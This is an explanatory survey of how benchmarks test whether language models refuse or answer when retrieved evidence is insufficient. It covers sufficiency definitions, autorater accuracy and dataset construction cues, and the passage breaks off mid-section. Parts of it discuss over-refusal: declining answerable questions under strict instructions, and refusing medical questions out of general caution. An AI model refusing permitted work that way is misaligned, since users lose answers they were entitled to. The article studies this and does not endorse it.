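# Measuring refusal and selective answering of language models when retrieved evidence is insufficient

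## What is insufficient retrieved evidence, and what should a model do with it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of documents, such as the public web or a company's internal files. A RAG system searches the collection for passages that match the question and gives the best matches, called the context, to the model along with the question. The model then writes a reply. The method exists because a language model on its own has only parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date and does not normally cover private files.

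Search often returns passages on the right subject that lack the one fact the user needs. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X. The model receives documents about Project X, but they give only the server's ID. The specifications are in another database, which the system would have to search using that ID. With only these documents, the model can either say that the specifications are missing or make up plausible ones.

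A context is sufficient if a definite, plausible answer to the question can be derived from it, and insufficient otherwise. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to answer because the information is lacking. Many papers call this abstention.

### Irrelevant passages, insufficient passages and unanswerable questions

Relevance and sufficiency come apart easily. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use a quiz question: the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after room 404 in a famous laboratory, so which laboratory was it? A passage on the history of the telephone would be irrelevant. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a moved page is highly relevant, and useless for this question. Only a passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. (The CERN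 story is a myth, which makes the example more instructive than its authors may have meant. A context can be sufficient and false, because sufficiency concerns whether the passages settle the question, and not whether they settle it correctly.)

Passages that almost answer the question are probably more dangerous than irrelevant ones, because they contain something of the right type for the model to copy. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built over 245 Korean regional policy reports, where a passage can give a figure that looks like the answer because it is for the right indicator, but is for the wrong year or region.

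A better passage would solve the problem in all these cases, but some questions can't be resolved by any passage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that call for refusal, separates several such cases. Some questions have no agreed answer and would stay unanswerable whatever details one added, some rest on a false premise, and in others the user's meaning is unclear. A separate category covers questions whose context lacks key details, which become answerable once someone supplies them. In one example, an owner whose dog has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog. A veterinary library will not contain the dog's weight, so the sensible reply is to ask for it instead of searching further.

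Datasets have not always made this distinction. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) took 800 questions in six languages that two existing datasets marked as unanswerable, and checked whether sources beyond the single Wikipedia article provided could answer them. Some were retrieval failures, because the answer was on the web in an article that the dataset had not paired with the question. Others were invalid, because the query was ill-defined or its premise was false. A system that searches again may find the answer in cases of retrieval failure, but the label "unanswerable" does not distinguish these from invalid questions.

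False premises are the hardest to separate from insufficient evidence, because a model can easily mistake a lack of evidence for a thing for evidence that the thing does not exist. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, giving them only pages from its fan-written encyclopedia as they stood on 31 March 2025. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The game added that item in July 2025, so the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give 0 points, but the correct number is 4. Qwen's reply treats insufficient evidence as a false premise, and a user who did not know about the update would have no reason to doubt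 it.

Tests differ in whether they include questions with false premises. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which formally defined sufficiency, left one dataset's false-premise questions out of its analysis. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes false premises among six defects that should trigger a refusal. The other five are: missing information, ambiguity, contradiction, requests for opinions that the facts cannot settle, and mismatched detail (such as a question about a city's average income when the context gives two people's salaries). Refusal rates from the two tests therefore measure slightly different behavior.

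### Refusing for lack of evidence and refusing harmful requests

"Refusal" has a better-known use, for a chatbot that declines to help with something dangerous. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, put both uses into one scheme. For an input *x* and a draft reply *y*, they define three scores between 0 and 1:

- *a*(*x*), the degree to which the input can be answered at all;
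- *c*(*x*, *y*), the model's confidence in its draft;
- *h*, the fit of the input and the draft with human values such as safety and privacy.

The system refuses if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise, it follows whatever rule its designer has chosen. An insufficient context lowers *a*, and a gap in the model's own knowledge lowers *c*. A request for a bomb recipe lowers *h* but may leave *a* and *c* at 1, since the model may be able to give the recipe with high confidence. Better passages can remove the reason for the first two kinds of refusal, but not the third.

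The distinction matters for scoring because a model can give the same reply, such as "I can't help with that", in either case. If it gives this reply to a question about drug doses and the retrieved passages lack the dose, it may have refused because the dose was missing or because it tends to refuse medical questions in general. Muhamed and colleagues therefore separate "selective refusal", which responds to flaws in the information, from "compliance refusal". Kirichenko and colleagues also set aside refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright.

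### Two policies for the same question

How a model should respond to insufficient context depends on which sources its operator lets it use. Under a context-only policy, it answers from the retrieved passages or refuses. Under a combined policy, it may also use its parametric knowledge, and it refuses only when the passages and that knowledge together are insufficient.

The policies can require opposite responses to the same question, as in an example from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). The question is who discovered the bacterium *Y. pestis*. According to the passage, Schuenemann and colleagues concluded in 2011 that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. Schuenemann could be mistaken for the answer, but the passage does not name the discoverer. Many language models can recall that Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium in 1894. A context-only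 policy still requires a refusal, because the correct answer is not in the passage, while a combined policy requires the model to answer "Yersin" because refusing would withhold something it could have told the user.

The context-only rule suits the policy researchers for whom Khoeurn and colleagues built their system, because they want every figure to come with the passage that supports it, and an answer from memory has no such passage. For a general assistant, the rule looks needlessly strict. Joren and colleagues treat the combined policy as the ideal, in which a model answers correctly if context and parametric knowledge together suffice, and otherwise refuses or asks for more information.

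Thakur and colleagues measured the effect of this choice. They took 299 *Minecraft* questions that the encyclopedia could answer and 243 that it could not, and gave nine model set-ups each question with only its top-ranked passage. With a context-only instruction taken from RefusalBench, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With an instruction that let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable questions.

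The top passage contained the target fact for only 46% of the answerable questions. "Answerable" here means answerable from the encyclopedia as a whole, so a model that follows a context-only instruction has to decline many of these questions even if it can recall the answer. Much of what counts as excessive refusal under the combined policy is therefore what the context-only policy requires, and the higher range should not be read as a failure of the models.

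The policies also differ in what a test-maker needs to know. In a context-only test, the question and the passages determine whether the model should refuse. In a combined test, the right response also depends on what the model can recall, so a small model that cannot recall Yersin should refuse, while a larger one that can should answer. Thakur and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about facts newer than both the documents and the models' training data, so neither source contains the answer and the model should refuse under both policies.

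### Six possible outcomes

Joren and colleagues classify replies as correct answers, wrong answers (which they call hallucinations) or refusals, and contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Together these give six possible combinations.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient context** | The intended result | The model misread or misused the evidence | The model declined although the evidence was there |
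| **Insufficient context** | Unsupported correct answer: a breach under a context-only policy, acceptable under a combined policy if the model really had the knowledge | An error under both policies | Right under a context-only policy; right under a combined policy only if the model also lacked the knowledge |

Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers. A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and refuses the other 40 has the same 60% accuracy as one that answers the same 60 correctly and invents answers to the rest, but most people would much rather use the first.

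The results in the sufficient row mostly reflect how the model used the evidence, since the search found what was needed. But if the retrieved page is wrong or disagrees with the test's answer key, a model that reports the page faithfully will be counted in the "wrong answer" cell.

A correct answer that the retrieved documents don't support is hard to judge, because it may come from memory or from luck and the reply looks the same either way. Joren and colleagues point out that a guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question. Thakur and colleagues deliberately keep questions that a model could answer correctly without support, such as whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. They count only a refusal as correct because, although reasoning by analogy may well give the right answer, neither the documents nor the model's training establishes it. One could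 object that a sensible person would offer the guess and label it as one. Wen and colleagues call such a reply partial abstention, and the grid has no cell for it.

### Where the tests came from

Tests of this behavior are older than RAG. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a system was given a paragraph and a question and had to pick out the words that answered it. Every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by choosing whatever phrase seemed most related. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. They paid crowdworkers to write questions that were on the paragraph's topic, so that word overlap alone would not show they were unanswerable, and that had a plausible wrong answer in the text. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph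 mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the plausible wrong answer.

On an unanswerable question, a system scored 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. On an answerable question, its score was F1, which measured the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. The best system at the time averaged 66.3 out of 100 on the test set, compared with 89.5 for humans, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the decoy that the crowdworkers had planted. The researchers also inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer.

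SQuAD 2.0 involved no search. Chen, Lin and colleagues extended the idea to RAG with the RGB benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023). They generated questions from recent news to keep parametric knowledge from biasing the results, collected web passages with a search engine, and sorted the passages by whether they contained the answer. One of RGB's four tests, "negative rejection", gives the model five passages that are relevant but do not contain the answer. Its instructions are to reply with a fixed sentence about insufficient information when the answer is missing.

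The six models from 2023 did badly. The highest rejection rates were 45% in English and 43.33% in Chinese, both for ChatGPT, under the more lenient measure, in which ChatGPT itself judged whether a reply amounted to a rejection. When only the exact rejection sentence counted, ChatGPT's rates were 24.67% and 5.33%. One model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, answered Germany, using information about the 2018 Games. These scores are now out of date, but *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare ways of supplying models with structured knowledge.

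A model that refused every question would score a 100% rejection rate on RGB's negative-rejection test, because the test contains no questions that the model should answer. SQuAD 2.0's combined score did not have this weakness.

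## How does the sufficient-context framework define and label sufficiency?

Joren and colleagues define a pair of question *Q* and context *C* as having sufficient context if and only if there is some answer *A*′ that is plausible for *Q*, given the information in *C*. "Plausible" mostly means that the answer is of the right type. For example, if the question asks where someone was born, *A*′ has to be a place.

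The definition does not mention a reference answer because Joren and colleagues wanted a label that a system could use while running, when there is no answer key. They also wanted findings that would hold even if test sets' answer keys contained mistakes. Without a reference answer, however, a false passage, such as the one about room 404 at CERN, can count as sufficient.

Read literally, the formal definition is too broad. If a passage contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, then New York is a plausible birthplace for Bob, so the context would count as sufficient. Joren and colleagues use this case as an example of insufficient context, so they must intend a stricter standard. Under their informal wording, the context must allow a "definitive" answer, and it is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

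*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, makes the strict version exact. Take every history of events compatible with what the reader can see, and work out the answer to the question in each one. The context is sufficient exactly when all of them give the same answer:

|{ *f*(*H*′, *q*) : *H*′ ∈ *W*(*C*) }| = 1

Here *W*(*C*) is the set of compatible histories and *f*(*H*′, *q*) is the answer to question *q* in history *H*′. The context in the Bob example fails this test because in some compatible histories his mother had moved to Chicago before his birth. The set always includes the true history, so a sufficient context can never lead to a false answer. That assumption makes sense for an agent's own records, but web pages can be wrong, so the looser definition is more useful for them.

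### Sufficiency and entailment

An entailment test checks whether the context supports a given answer *A*. If it does, *A* can serve as the *A*′ in the definition, so entailment implies sufficiency. The reverse does not hold, because the context may support an answer other than *A*.

For example, Rashtchian and Juan use a question from the FreshQA dataset that asks how many food allergens have mandatory labeling in the United States. The reference answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023. If a search returns an undated older page that lists eight, the context is sufficient because it answers the question, even though it does not entail "nine". A model that answers "eight" has used its evidence properly, but an entailment test would wrongly mark the search as having returned nothing useful.

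### Multi-hop questions and ambiguity

Joren and colleagues add three remarks on difficult cases. One is about multi-hop questions, which require a reader to combine several facts. The reader may combine facts from the context but may not supply a missing connection. The context in Bob's case becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

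The other two remarks are about ambiguity. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because it has an answer whichever Mia the user meant. For "What country does Ali live in?", the context includes only that Ali lives in Paris. They call this insufficient because Ali could live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

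Both contexts leave two candidate answers, but the verdicts are consistent if a sufficient context must establish one answer for each reading of the question. Both facts about the Mias are true, and only what the user meant is unclear, so a reply that gives both sports is complete. Ali lives in one country, and the evidence doesn't establish which, so "France or the United States" leaves the question unresolved.

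The written condition for ambiguous questions differs slightly from this rule. It requires that the context "can disambiguate the query", which the passages about the two Mias can't do because they only list the options. At least one label also departs from the Mia verdict. The question "Who is the spouse of a cast member from King of the Mountain?" came with a context that named many cast members, and the labeling model marked it insufficient because nothing showed which spouse was meant. Under the Mia verdict, the context would be sufficient if it named the spouses.

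The train to Marseille also does not prove that the answer is France, since a Texan on vacation could take it. Joren and colleagues accept the context as sufficient because the train makes France "almost certain". Under the all-histories definition, the context would still be insufficient, as would much of what people ordinarily treat as an answer.

### The autorater and its test on 115 items

Joren and colleagues labeled whole datasets with an autorater, a model that labels test items. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to list the questions it would have to settle, including any about assumptions in the user's question or about arithmetic. The model then answered each one and gave a label of 1 or 0. The better version of the prompt also contained one worked example, about the year in which the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According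 to the example's passages, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001. The prompt has no rule for ambiguity, which may be why the label for *King of the Mountain* differs from the Mia verdict.

Human experts labeled 115 question-context pairs from the PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions datasets as the standard for comparison. Joren and colleagues deliberately made the set hard, with contexts that often named the person or thing in the question without answering it. They compared the autorater with FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating; TRUE-NLI, a model trained to detect entailment; and a plain search for the reference answer's text.

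| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Insufficient items called sufficient (of 53) | Sufficient items called insufficient (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

The error counts follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of items labeled sufficient that really are, and recall is the share of sufficient items that get that label. TRUE-NLI had a precision of 0.938 and a recall of 0.726, as one would expect if entailment implies sufficiency but not the reverse. The low recall is probably also partly due to chunking. Joren and colleagues split each context into chunks and kept the highest entailment score from any single chunk,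 so the method could miss evidence spread over several. They also chose the TRUE-NLI cutoff that gave the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on these same 115 items, so its results are somewhat inflated.

The Gemini autorater's 93% accuracy comes from 107 correct labels out of 115, which gives a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 115), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 87% to 96% by Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 100%. Gemini's lead over FLAMe is only six items, which would be significant in a paired test at the 5% level only if FLAMe was wrong on every item that Gemini got wrong. Its lead over TRUE-NLI is 12 items, which would be significant however the errors overlapped.

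This interval accounts only for sampling error in drawing these 115 items from a larger pool of similar ones. Rashtchian and Juan report that the team improved the prompt with several strategies before measuring its accuracy. If the team compared prompts on the same items, 93% is somewhat optimistic. That accuracy also may not hold for other kinds of questions, and none of the 115 items came from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, two of the three datasets that the autorater later labeled.

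### How often standard datasets supply sufficient context

Joren and colleagues labeled the contexts for 452 questions from FreshQA and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. FreshQA's contexts are web pages that people chose to support the answers, and the autorater rated 77.4% of these contexts sufficient. For HotpotQA, a search system retrieved the top five Wikipedia passages, and 44% of the contexts were sufficient. MuSiQue comes with 20 fixed passages per question, and 44.6% of its contexts were sufficient.

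The share of questions with sufficient context can differ between parts of the same dataset. In HotpotQA, it was 44% in the development set, which researchers use for testing, but over 88% in the training set. A researcher who tuned a refusal method on the training questions would have seen few cases that called for refusal.

The length limit mattered less. Joren and colleagues cut each context off at 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 modestly increased the share of sufficient contexts, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference, so they used 6,000 for the rest of their work.

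### Why did over half of MuSiQue come out as insufficient?

The autorater labeled 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, even though the questions came from the "answerable" part of the dataset, where the 20 passages are supposed to include all the evidence. Either the passages often lack some of that evidence or the autorater often mislabels sufficient contexts.

*MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced the dataset, built each question by linking two to four simple ones, each with a passage that answers it, so that the answer to one became part of the next. Crowdworkers checked that the two questions in each link referred to the same thing, then wrote a single question covering the whole chain. The context contains the passage for every step, plus distractors.

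Suppose the autorater made errors at the same rates on MuSiQue as on the 115 items. If *s* is the true share of sufficient contexts, then

0.446 = (58/62)*s* + (4/53)(1 − *s*)

which gives *s* ≈ 0.43, so about 57% of the questions would really lack evidence. Human results make this hard to believe. On 125 questions, crowdworkers who saw all 20 passages scored 78.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, and 93.9 for picking out the supporting passages. People could not do so well if most of the evidence were missing.

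MuSiQue does have gaps in its evidence. One of its creators checked 50 random items from the version that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and agreed with the label on 45. Even if the other five were all labeled answerable, they would be only about a fifth of the answerable items in the sample. *ConRAG* (2026), which used 2,066 MuSiQue questions to test a search method, found that 312 (15%) had at least one link in the reasoning chain that no supporting document backed. The check looked for matching words, so it could miss a synonym or accept two names that merely appear together. Some failures also occurred because a model misidentified the starting point of the chain. Missing evidence might therefore explain 10 to 20 of the 55 percentage points.

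Most of the rest is probably due to the autorater, which seems to have been too strict or to have failed to follow long chains of reasoning. Joren and colleagues give examples of both among the items that it labeled insufficient but models answered correctly. One question asks who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes this as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but doesn't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Most people would accept the connection, but it fails a strict reading of the rule on multi-hop questions. Another question asks how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year. The context is sufficient under the definition because it lists events and winners that a patient reader could cross-reference.

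GPT-4o also correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions whose contexts the autorater labeled insufficient. Some of those answers may have come from the model's memory, so this result is weaker evidence of mislabeling than the human scores.

Later tests of the same prompt also suggest that the autorater mislabels some examples. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran the prompt on GPT-4o and compared its output with labels based on how each dataset was built. It was 84.0% accurate on HotpotQA and 82.9% on SQuAD 2.0, but only 64.9% on a set of answerable MuSiQue questions and versions of them with supporting passages removed. On MuSiQue's own mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, it scored 59.5%, where guessing would score about 50%. Jain and Garimella first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without any passages, so their items may have been harder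 than average.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) got better results with a newer model in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, where they ran the prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from September 2026, as a comparison for their own scorer. They paired sufficient contexts with insufficient ones and measured how often the sufficient one got the higher label, counting ties as half. The result was 0.788 on MuSiQue and 0.784 on average over six datasets, where chance is 0.5. Between 26% and 57% of pairs tied, depending on the dataset, because a yes-or-no label can't rank two contexts that both get a "yes".

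With yes-or-no labels, this measure equals the average of the accuracies on sufficient and insufficient items, weighted by the number of pairs, so it can be compared with the original test, where that average was 93%. On MuSiQue, a model two years newer reached only 79%. The same prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.540 over the six datasets, so the term "sufficient-context autorater" covers different instruments with different error rates.

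The direction of the errors may also change with the dataset. The original autorater made four false positives and four false negatives on the 115 items. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports results on HotpotQA for a different sufficiency judge, part of a system that searches repeatedly. That judge had a false-positive rate of 6.44% but labeled 31.60% of sufficient contexts insufficient. A bias toward "insufficient" may suit a system that can search again, but in a test of refusal it puts answerable questions in the group where the model is supposed to refuse.

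### Strictness, grades and labels that depend on the model

Some disagreements over labels are not errors. Jain and Garimella give the example of a question about how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the accompanying passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run a model labeled the passage sufficient, and in another it labeled it insufficient on the grounds that the figure covered the whole year's earnings. The reference label is "sufficient", though "insufficient" seems more accurate.

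FaithEval, a dataset built by removing the sentence that contained the answer, has the opposite problem. One question asks what teachers are at high risk for, and the deleted sentence said "occupational burnout". The remaining text names occupational stress as a hazard of the job. FaithEval labels this context "insufficient" because it no longer entails the original answer. Under the definition of Joren and colleagues, however, "occupational stress" is a plausible answer, so the context is arguably sufficient. Retests that base their labels on deleted evidence therefore measure partly the autorater's mistakes and partly a difference in definition.

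Jain and Garimella conclude that sufficiency lies on a spectrum, from evidence that supports an answer by reasonable inference to evidence that states it literally. In their method, a model proposes what information is missing and then checks whether it is. Accuracy on FaithEval rose from 57.6% with a lenient check to 90.2% with instructions to reject inferences, a larger gain than most differences between methods.

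Human judges disagree as well. For *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of social media rumors, two reviewers independently labeled 600 sets of evidence for sufficiency and agreed on 82% of them. *SkillPager* (2026), which selects parts of instruction documents for AI agents, compared a model's sufficiency labels with human ones on 96 items and found 82.3% agreement. The model's three votes had split on half of those items, so the sample was harder than usual. Both tasks differ from question answering, but these results suggest that 93% may be close to the most that any autorater could achieve on difficult material.

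One response is to use more than two labels. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) graded 200 contexts built from passages known to contain the answer. It rated 88% sufficient, 8% borderline (the answer was there but easy to miss) and 4% insufficient, although the answer's text appeared in all 200. A middle grade lets researchers check whether their results depend on the borderline cases. Joren and colleagues themselves suggest an autorater that gives a score instead of a yes or no.

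*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) goes further and defines sufficiency as a probability. For a question and its evidence, together called *x*, the score *p*\*(*x*) is the chance that a particular model's answer matches the reference answer, estimated by having the model answer repeatedly. The same passages can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. A passage that omits who discovered *Y. pestis* would be sufficient for a model that remembers the name. This definition suits a combined policy, but under a context-only policy it would wrongly reward answering from memory. It also reintroduces the reference answer, so the old page listing eight allergens would score near zero for a model that trusted it. Chen, Hua and Xiao instead treat sufficiency as a property of the question and passages, not of the model.

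Researchers can also label sufficiency without an autorater if a dataset marks its evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats a set of passages as sufficient if it contains a complete set of the evidence that human annotators marked as enough to judge a claim. This avoids the autorater's errors, but the annotators may not have marked all the useful evidence. If the search misses the marked evidence but finds a different page that settles the claim equally well, the method can't label the passages sufficient.

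## How are test cases with insufficient evidence built, and what gives the label away?

Researchers can get test cases with insufficient evidence in two basic ways. They can run an ordinary search and label whatever comes back, as Joren and colleagues did with their autorater. Or they can take a question they know has sufficient evidence and change something so that the evidence no longer suffices. This gives them a matched pair of nearly identical cases with opposite labels.

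In the labeling route, the gaps in evidence come from real searches. But the labels include the autorater's errors, and the sufficient and insufficient groups contain different questions. Searches probably fail more often on obscure subjects and on questions that take several steps, so a model may do worse on the insufficient group because the questions are harder rather than because evidence is missing.

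In a matched pair of answerable and unanswerable items, the test-maker knows exactly what changed. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a study of linguistic puzzles, points out that benchmarks often include unanswerable items with no answerable counterpart. Each of its own unsolvable puzzles is a solvable puzzle with one example deleted.

The way test cases are built can reveal their labels. Participants in a shared task on conversational RAG reported that all the unanswerable items for answer generation came with no reference passages (*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, 2026). A system could get these items right by refusing whenever it received no passages, without judging any evidence.

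### Three ways to build a matched pair

Chen, Hua and Xiao illustrate three constructions with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" Two passages together answer it, one by naming Bong Joon-ho as the film's director and the other by giving his year of birth, 1969.

| Construction | Question | Passages | What stays the same | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sufficient) | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director; birth year | – | – |
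| Deletion | Same | Director | Question | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | Same | Director; an award the film won in 2019 | Question and number of passages | Something about the new passage |
| Question swap | *Where* was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director; birth year | Passages | Wording of the question |

The substituted passage also happens to contain a year, so a careless model has a wrong answer of the right type to copy.

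*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes evidence from invented news. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, with 20 to 30 one-sentence facts per event. It then wrote news articles that each covered a chosen subset of an event's facts, and questions that usually needed two facts. Because the researchers know which facts each article contains, they can make a context insufficient by leaving out the articles that contain a needed fact.

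Filtering removed 1,122 questions (42.5%) that GPT-4o could not answer from the chosen facts alone. People then checked 350 cases, and the majority of three annotators agreed with the reference answer in 94% of them.

In one test case, the question is what the author of an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about an ethical certification program. The first fact needed is that Selvia Renek wrote the piece, and the second is that Renek doubted whether the program would be robust enough. Removing the second fact takes the answer out of the context, whereas removing only the first leaves the answer there with nothing to connect it to the question.

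The models that Glockner and colleagues tested were worse at detecting the second kind of gap. When they failed to refuse in such cases, they gave the original answer 69.7–90.7% of the time. The difficulty of a deletion test therefore depends on which fact the test-maker removes.

NeoQA also contains over 5,800 unanswerable questions made by changing a few words in the question. One asks what Renek questioned about the *cost* of the program, a detail that contradicts the articles. Another adds a detail about exploitative labor practices that no article confirms.

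*MuSiQue* makes an unanswerable version of every answerable question by picking one of the question's component questions at random and rebuilding the 20-passage context so that the answer to that component appears nowhere in it. For example, answering "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires finding that the first president was Sam Nujoma and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. If the first step is picked, no passage may contain Nujoma's name, which also rules out any passage stating that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma. This is stricter than removing only the passages that annotators marked as evidence, since annotators may have missed some.

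The creators also limited the distractors to passages that support other questions. When they drew distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that saw the passages without the question could pick out the supporting ones with an F1 score of 66.4 out of 100. With the limited set, its score fell to 0.

MuSiQue scores each pair of contexts together. If a system correctly judges whether each context is sufficient, it gets its answer score on the answerable one. Otherwise it gets 0. A system that always answers or always refuses therefore scores 0. The best system scored 34.8, compared with 52.3 on the answerable questions alone.

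To check for shortcuts, the creators also tested a model that saw only the question, which scored 0.0, and one that saw only the passages, which scored 1.6. Neither score shows whether the passages give away the sufficiency label. Both halves of a pair have the same question, so the question-only model necessarily gave the same verdict on both and got one wrong. The passages-only model also had to supply the answer, and it scored only 3.7 even on the answerable questions alone.

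SQuAD 2.0 keeps the paragraph fixed and changes the question. The paragraph answers some of the questions, but crowdworkers wrote the rest to look answerable when they aren't. Other test-makers edit the passages instead, as Muhamed and colleagues did in RefusalBench with changes of graded severity.

### How much do the traces give away?

Chen, Hua and Xiao measured this with pairwise accuracy, which they also used to test the sufficiency prompt. It is the share of pairs in which a scorer ranks the sufficient case higher, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. A result far below 0.5 also gives the label away, because one can reverse the ranking. They paired only cases from the same example, so that a scorer could not benefit from differences between unrelated questions.

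The simplest scorer tested is the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, it distinguishes a passage's own answerable questions from unrelated ones with an accuracy of 0.993, but from the crowdworkers' near-miss questions with an accuracy of only 0.573. A test that creates insufficient evidence by pairing passages with random questions therefore measures little beyond word matching.

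Chen, Hua and Xiao then audited six sets of pairs for four cues, none of which establishes that the passages answer the question:

- the number of passages;
- the question's wording, using a classifier trained on questions alone;
- the lowest word coverage, which is the smallest share of the question's words found in any one passage, with rare words counting for more;
- the passages' wording, using a classifier trained on passages alone.

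They repeated the last two measurements after adding the same 20 passages to both sides of each pair. The arrows in the table show the change.

| Dataset | What changes | Number of passages | Question only | Lowest word coverage | Passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.577 → 0.535 | 0.500 → 0.484 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Question | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.939 → 0.544 | 0.500 → 0.490 |
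| NeoQA | Passages (deletion) | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.489 → 0.500 | 0.568 → 0.515 |
| HotpotQA, rebuilt | Passages (substitution) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.941 → 0.510 | 0.763 → 0.743 |
| MuSiQue | Passages (substitution) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.524 → 0.502 | 0.759 → 0.768 |
| IIRC | Often both | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.248 → 0.500 | 0.839 → 0.665 |

In IIRC, a dataset of questions about incomplete texts, each question comes with its own set of passages. The sets for answerable questions are usually larger, so predicting the label by counting passages scores 0.891. When Chen, Hua and Xiao gave GPT-6 Luna the sufficiency prompt, it scored only 0.813 on the same pairs. NeoQA uses deletion but largely avoids this problem, because its contexts range from one to 120 passages, which makes one missing article hard to detect from the passage count.

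Chen, Hua and Xiao built their own version of HotpotQA by replacing a supporting passage with a distractor from another question. The typical distractor contained 4.6% of the question's weighted words, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. Predicting the label from the lowest word coverage therefore scored 0.941, while GPT-6 Luna scored 0.764. For half of the pairs, they chose a distractor whose title shared a word with the removed passage's title, but this evidently didn't hide the difference.

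The pairs from new Wikipedia articles show how a quality check can create a cue. A model wrote unanswerable questions by replacing a name or adding a false detail, and a program confirmed that the new name did not appear in the passage. This check helps make the label correct, but it also guarantees that the unanswerable question contains a name missing from the passage. The researchers had used three rounds of filtering to remove the questions whose wording best predicted the label, yet a classifier given only the remaining questions still scored 0.656.

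Adding passages hides some of these cues. With 20 extra passages on both sides of each HotpotQA pair, one of the additions usually has the lowest coverage, so the two sides tie in 97.9% of pairs and the cue's score falls to 0.510. But the suspicious distractor is still there, and a different statistic might find it. The passages-only classifier still scores 0.743.

The same classifier scores 0.759 on MuSiQue, which the creators' own check could not have revealed. One possible reason is that MuSiQue uses some component questions as many as 100 times, so their supporting passages recur and a classifier may learn to recognize them. Such a cue mainly helps methods trained on the dataset. A general-purpose model that sees each case once has no obvious way to exploit it, though it could use word overlap or the number of passages without any training.

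### Judging sufficiency before there is an answer

Chen, Hua and Xiao also built their own scorer, RINSE, which rates sufficiency from the question and passages before any model writes an answer. It combines three scores, which they call readers:

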